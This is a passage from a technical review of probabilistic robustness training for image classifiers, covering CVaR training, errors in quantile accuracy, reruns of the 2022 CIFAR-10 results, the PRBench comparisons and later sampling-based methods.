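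The method becomes erratic when ρM is below 1. At ρ = 0.01, ρM is 0.2, so the slope in α is 1 if no loss is above α and −4 if one is. The slope is never zero, so α keeps moving up and down around the largest loss. When α is just below that loss, the weight update is five times the loss's gradient, and when α is just above it, the update is zero. With a step size of 1, a single loss above α raises α by 4, although random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Robey and colleagues mention that training was unstable at small ρ, and these jumps may be one reason.

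For every tolerance ρ up to 0.05, the exact CVaR of 20 sampled losses is the largest of them, so 20 draws are also too few to distinguish between these tolerances.

At the other extreme, Robey and colleagues tried values of ρ up to 4. If ρ is above 1, the slope with respect to α is positive even when every loss is above α, so α keeps falling. Once α is below all the losses, the weight update is the average gradient over all M draws, divided by ρ. The method is then ordinary training on random perturbations, with 20 draws per image and a smaller step.

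The researchers were surprised that larger values of ρ tended to give better results on their measure of probabilistic robustness. They thought the instability at small ρ might explain this. They also found that more draws per image gave more robustness. The number of draws may therefore matter more than the emphasis on the worst ones.

Bungert and colleagues' repaired loss also penalises errors on the unaltered image, and training with it required only one change to the algorithm. For each image, the algorithm now compares the estimated CVaR with the loss on the unaltered image and follows the gradient of the larger one.

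### What the learning theorems still cover

The CVaR of the cross-entropy is not a function of P. Suppose two networks both fail on 3% of an image's perturbations. On those failures, the first gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.01. Each failure then has a cross-entropy of 0.92 for the first network and 4.61 for the second, so their CVaRs differ although P is the same. The theorem on Lipschitz losses of the margin therefore does not apply to this training objective as it stands.

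The CVaR of the cross-entropy still gives an upper bound on the capped linear loss. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives some wrong label at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct label then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Dividing the cross-entropy by ln 2 therefore gives a loss that is never below the 0-1 loss. CVaR preserves this ordering, and the CVaR of the 0-1 loss is the capped linear loss. For example, if the exact CVaR of the cross-entropy averages 0.1 over the training set, the capped linear loss averages at most about 0.14.

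For binary classifiers with finite VC dimension and enough data, uniform convergence extends this bound to new inputs. But the bound does not show that the trained network is close to the best in its hypothesis class. It also requires the exact CVaR, which 20 draws estimate only roughly.

### Quantile accuracy and its sampling error

Robey and colleagues measure success by quantile accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under at least a 1 − ρ fraction of perturbations. Quantile accuracy equals 1 minus the threshold risk. They draw 100 perturbations of each test image, so at ρ = 0.01 an image counts toward quantile accuracy if the network misclassifies at most one of them.

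This test is imprecise for images near the tolerance. If the true P is 0.02, twice the tolerance, the chance of at most one error is

0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 · 0.02 · 0.98⁹⁹ = 0.40,

so the image still passes about 40% of the time. An image with P = 0.03 passes 19% of the time, while one with P exactly at the tolerance of 0.01 fails 26% of the time. A larger test set does not remove this error, because about 40% of the images with P = 0.02 will pass however many there are. More draws per image do help. With 1,000 draws, an image with P = 0.02 passes only about 1% of the time.

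### The 2022 results and the 2026 reruns

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. They drew perturbations uniformly from changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings it back within the allowed limit. PGD training uses the same kind of attack on the training images. The table gives their results and those from reruns by Bungert and colleagues, who used a version of the same code.

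| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2022) | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random perturbations (2022) | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD (2022) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CVaR (2022) | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| CVaR, training ρ = 0.01 (2026) | 81.73% | 0.24% | 69.96% |
| CVaR, training ρ = 0.1 (2026) | 88.28% | 0.19% | 78.28% |
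| CVaR, training ρ = 0.3 (2026) | 89.97% | 7.20% | 80.87% |
| CVaR, training ρ = 0.5 (2026) | 90.74% | 1.99% | 81.57% |

In 2022, CVaR training seemed to nearly match the accuracy of ordinary training while achieving the highest quantile accuracy, six points above PGD training and more than five above every other method. Networks trained with the tilted loss and the L^q norm reached only 76.46% and 74.76%, less than ordinary training. But the CVaR network classified only 0.71% of attacked images correctly, so its low failure fraction gave almost no protection against an attack that searches for failures, as the calculation for high dimensions would suggest.

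CVaR training had a smaller advantage on the other datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its quantile accuracy was 98.54%, compared with 98.34% for PGD training. Its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD training. On SVHN, a set of house number photographs, CVaR training led the next best method by 1.8 points.

The reruns did not reproduce the CIFAR-10 result. At every training tolerance, quantile accuracy was at least seven points below the 2022 figure and below the 2022 result for PGD training. Training at the test tolerance of 0.01 gave the worst result. The repaired loss did about as well as the original, with quantile accuracies from 68.80% to 81.21%.

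Both groups used 20 draws per image in training and 100 in testing, but their protocols differed in other ways:

- Robey and colleagues chose the training ρ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, while Bungert and colleagues fixed it at four values up to 0.5.
- Robey and colleagues chose the number of steps on α from values between 1 and 20, while Bungert and colleagues always used 5.
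- Robey and colleagues used a step size of 1 for α throughout, while Bungert and colleagues reduced it to 0.1 at ρ = 0.01.
- Bungert and colleagues averaged three runs and selected models by clean accuracy on validation data.

The wider range of ρ could explain part of the gap, since larger values did better in both studies. But neither study isolates the cause, so the 88.55% is weak evidence for CVaR training.

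The reruns also cast doubt on the 2022 finding that lowering ρ reduces clean accuracy but improves accuracy under attack. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 1.68% to 10.76% as ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.01. On CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy fell by nine percentage points over the same range, and accuracy under attack also fell.

### Attacks compared with random draws

The largest comparison so far is PRBench, in which Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets. They compared two sampling-based methods (CVaR and training on one random perturbation of each image), six attack-based methods, and AT-PR, a hybrid from 2025. AT-PR runs several PGD attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example that appears to have the largest region of errors around it. The idea is that correcting that region should reduce P the most.

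PRBench redefines quantile accuracy to cover only test images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Zhang and colleagues exclude the others, arguing that a network that consistently gives the same wrong label is not robust in any useful sense. But Robey and colleagues' formula already counts a consistently mislabeled image as a failure, because it requires the correct label. Excluding such images therefore raises the scores, especially for networks with low clean accuracy.

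Dividing the 2022 quantile accuracies by clean accuracy puts PGD training (about 98%) ahead of CVaR training (about 94%), reversing their original ranking.

The next table shows PRBench's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The "all images" column gives quantile accuracy multiplied by clean accuracy, which allows a rough comparison with the earlier table. KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training whose attack searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities.

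| Training | Clean accuracy | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 0.01, correct images | The same, all images | Average P, changes up to 0.03 | Average P, changes up to 0.1 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 2.36% | 38.35% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0.88% | 17.68% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 1.33% | 21.38% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 0.37% | 3.41% | 30 |
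| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% | 0.37% | 3.46% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 98.24% | 84.8% | 0.32% | 2.99% | 160 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so 0.03 is about 8 levels, the size used in training. The average P again covers only images the network classifies correctly.

On those images, the attack-based methods and AT-PR have much lower failure fractions. The advantage is largest when perturbations are about three times the size used in training, where the failure fraction is 3% for PGD training and 18% for uniform noise training. PGD training also does well under noise from other distributions. At a perturbation size of 0.12, its average P is 5% for uniform noise and just under 9% for Gaussian and Laplace noise. This fits the earlier result that robust ERM protects against any μ fixed in advance.

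At the training size, uniform noise does best in the "all images" column. Its network correctly classifies about 93% of randomly perturbed images, compared with 84% for PGD training. PGD training loses more from its lower clean accuracy than it gains from its lower P. At a size of 0.1, KL-PGD does best with about 85%, followed by PGD with 81% and uniform noise with 78%.

The type of noise also matters. A network trained on Gaussian noise has a clean accuracy of 93.32%. On images perturbed with uniform noise of size 0.08, it is right about 90% of the time, more often than networks trained with PGD or KL-PGD. At size 0.12, its accuracy is about 80%, roughly the same as with PGD and below the 83% with KL-PGD.

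CVaR training does worse than training with uniform noise on clean accuracy and failure fraction, and it takes twenty times as long. Its clean accuracy is close to what Bungert and colleagues found in their reruns and well below the 2022 figure. An epoch of CVaR training also takes twice as long as an epoch of PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had presented their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

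The networks differ most under attack. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the attack-based networks classify 45–49% of images correctly and the noise-trained network classifies none correctly. The CVaR network's accuracy is 42% under a ten-step PGD attack, 33% with twenty steps, and zero under a different attack, so the PGD search was probably stalling.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to reduce P, because attack-based training already does so. Their results support this for large perturbations and for systems that must also resist attacks, but not for small random disturbances, where training on one noisy copy of each image gives better overall accuracy in a tenth of the time.

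### The generalisation gap

PRBench also measures the generalisation gap, which is how much lower the share of correctly classified perturbations is on test images than on training images. At the perturbation size used in training, the gap is 3.9 points for CVaR, 4.8 for uniform noise, 6.2 for ordinary training and 11.4 for PGD training. Sampling-based training has the smaller gap, but attack-based methods vary widely. The gap is 7.3 points for KL-PGD and 5.3 for adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked copies of an image, but adversarial logit pairing has a clean accuracy of only 74%.

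The calculation of these gaps must include misclassified images. The network trained with PGD correctly classifies 99.63% of the perturbations of test images that it classifies correctly, so the gap on those images could be at most 0.37 points. Much of the 11.4-point gap therefore probably reflects ordinary overfitting, in which the network misclassifies more test images than training images even without perturbations.

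Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothness of the objectives. In attack-based training, a small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the gradient jumps. These jumps add a term to their bound on the generalisation gap. They argue that the CVaR objective is smooth and avoids the extra term, but this is doubtful for the objective as trained. With 20 draws and a tolerance of 0.05 or less, the sampled CVaR is the largest of 20 losses, and its gradient jumps in the same way.

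### Risk measures and searches over distributions

*PRASS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier variant, replaces CVaR with the entropic value at risk. Every sampled loss then affects the objective, with larger losses counting more, whereas CVaR uses only the losses in the tail. PRASS also adjusts the parameters of the perturbation distribution μ during training to find one under which the network does badly, much like the adversary of Ahmadi and colleagues. The paper reports better results than earlier robust training methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PRBench treats PRASS as a relative of CVaR training and does not list separate results for it.

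*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, appeared in September 2026 and combines an attack with ideas from sampling. For each training image x, the method starts from a completely random image z and takes 100 gradient steps to reduce

0.3·‖z − x‖² − 0.42·ℓ(z),

adding a little noise at each step. The first term pulls z towards the original image, and the second favours a high cross-entropy loss ℓ. The network then trains on the resulting images, with slightly lower weights for those with high losses.

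The method's theoretical basis is an upper bound on P. Zhang and colleagues state it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to

P ≤ (average cross-entropy under μ)/(smallest cross-entropy an error can have).

Lowering this bound mainly means lowering the average loss on random perturbations, as noise training does. They prove that with exact weights and many samples, their update approaches the gradient of that average loss. In practice, they use much more even weights because the exact ones would concentrate training on the easiest images.

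The experimental settings also differ greatly from the method's theory. The distance term corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make any image unrecognisable. Sampling correctly with the step size of 0.3 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step, but the experiments use 0.001. The procedure therefore behaves much more like an attack with a distance penalty than like random sampling.

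Zhang and colleagues compare the method only with ordinary training, attack-based training and AT-PR. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18. Clean logit pairing (CLP) trains on unaltered images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on those images and on attacked copies of them.

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Average P, noise scale 0.1 | Average P, noise scale 0.2 |
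|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 4.47% | 19.38% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 4.74% | 22.97% |
| CIFAR-10, CLP | 83.23% | 44.11% | 4.63% | 21.23% |
| CIFAR-100, new method | 53.54% | 17.50% | 9.23% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 10.73% | 53.10% |
| CIFAR-100, CLP | 55.71% | 22.08% | 9.95% | 45.47% |

The new method had the lowest P in all 16 comparisons, across two datasets, two architectures and four noise scales. At a scale of 0.1, its lead over the best competitor was at most about a third of a point. For the ResNet-18, the lead was clearer at larger scales and reached 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. Part of this lead may come from the size of the training perturbations, because the competing attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, while the new method has no fixed limit.

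Here too, P appears to count only correctly classified images, since a network with 82% clean accuracy is very unlikely to classify 96% of all perturbed images correctly. If we multiply P by clean accuracy, CLP leads at a scale of 0.1 on both datasets, with about 79% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images classified correctly, compared with 78.8% for the new method. At a scale of 0.2, the new method leads by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and nearly two on CIFAR-100.

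Zhang and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement to the lower weights for high-loss images. Removing the weights raised P at a scale of 0.2 from 32.88% to 36.02% for a larger network on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference for the ResNet-18. The weight of an image with loss ℓ is proportional to e^(−0.001ℓ), so losses of 0 and 10 receive weights only 1% apart. Such a small difference seems unlikely to produce a three-point improvement, and chance variation between training runs may explain part of the improvement.
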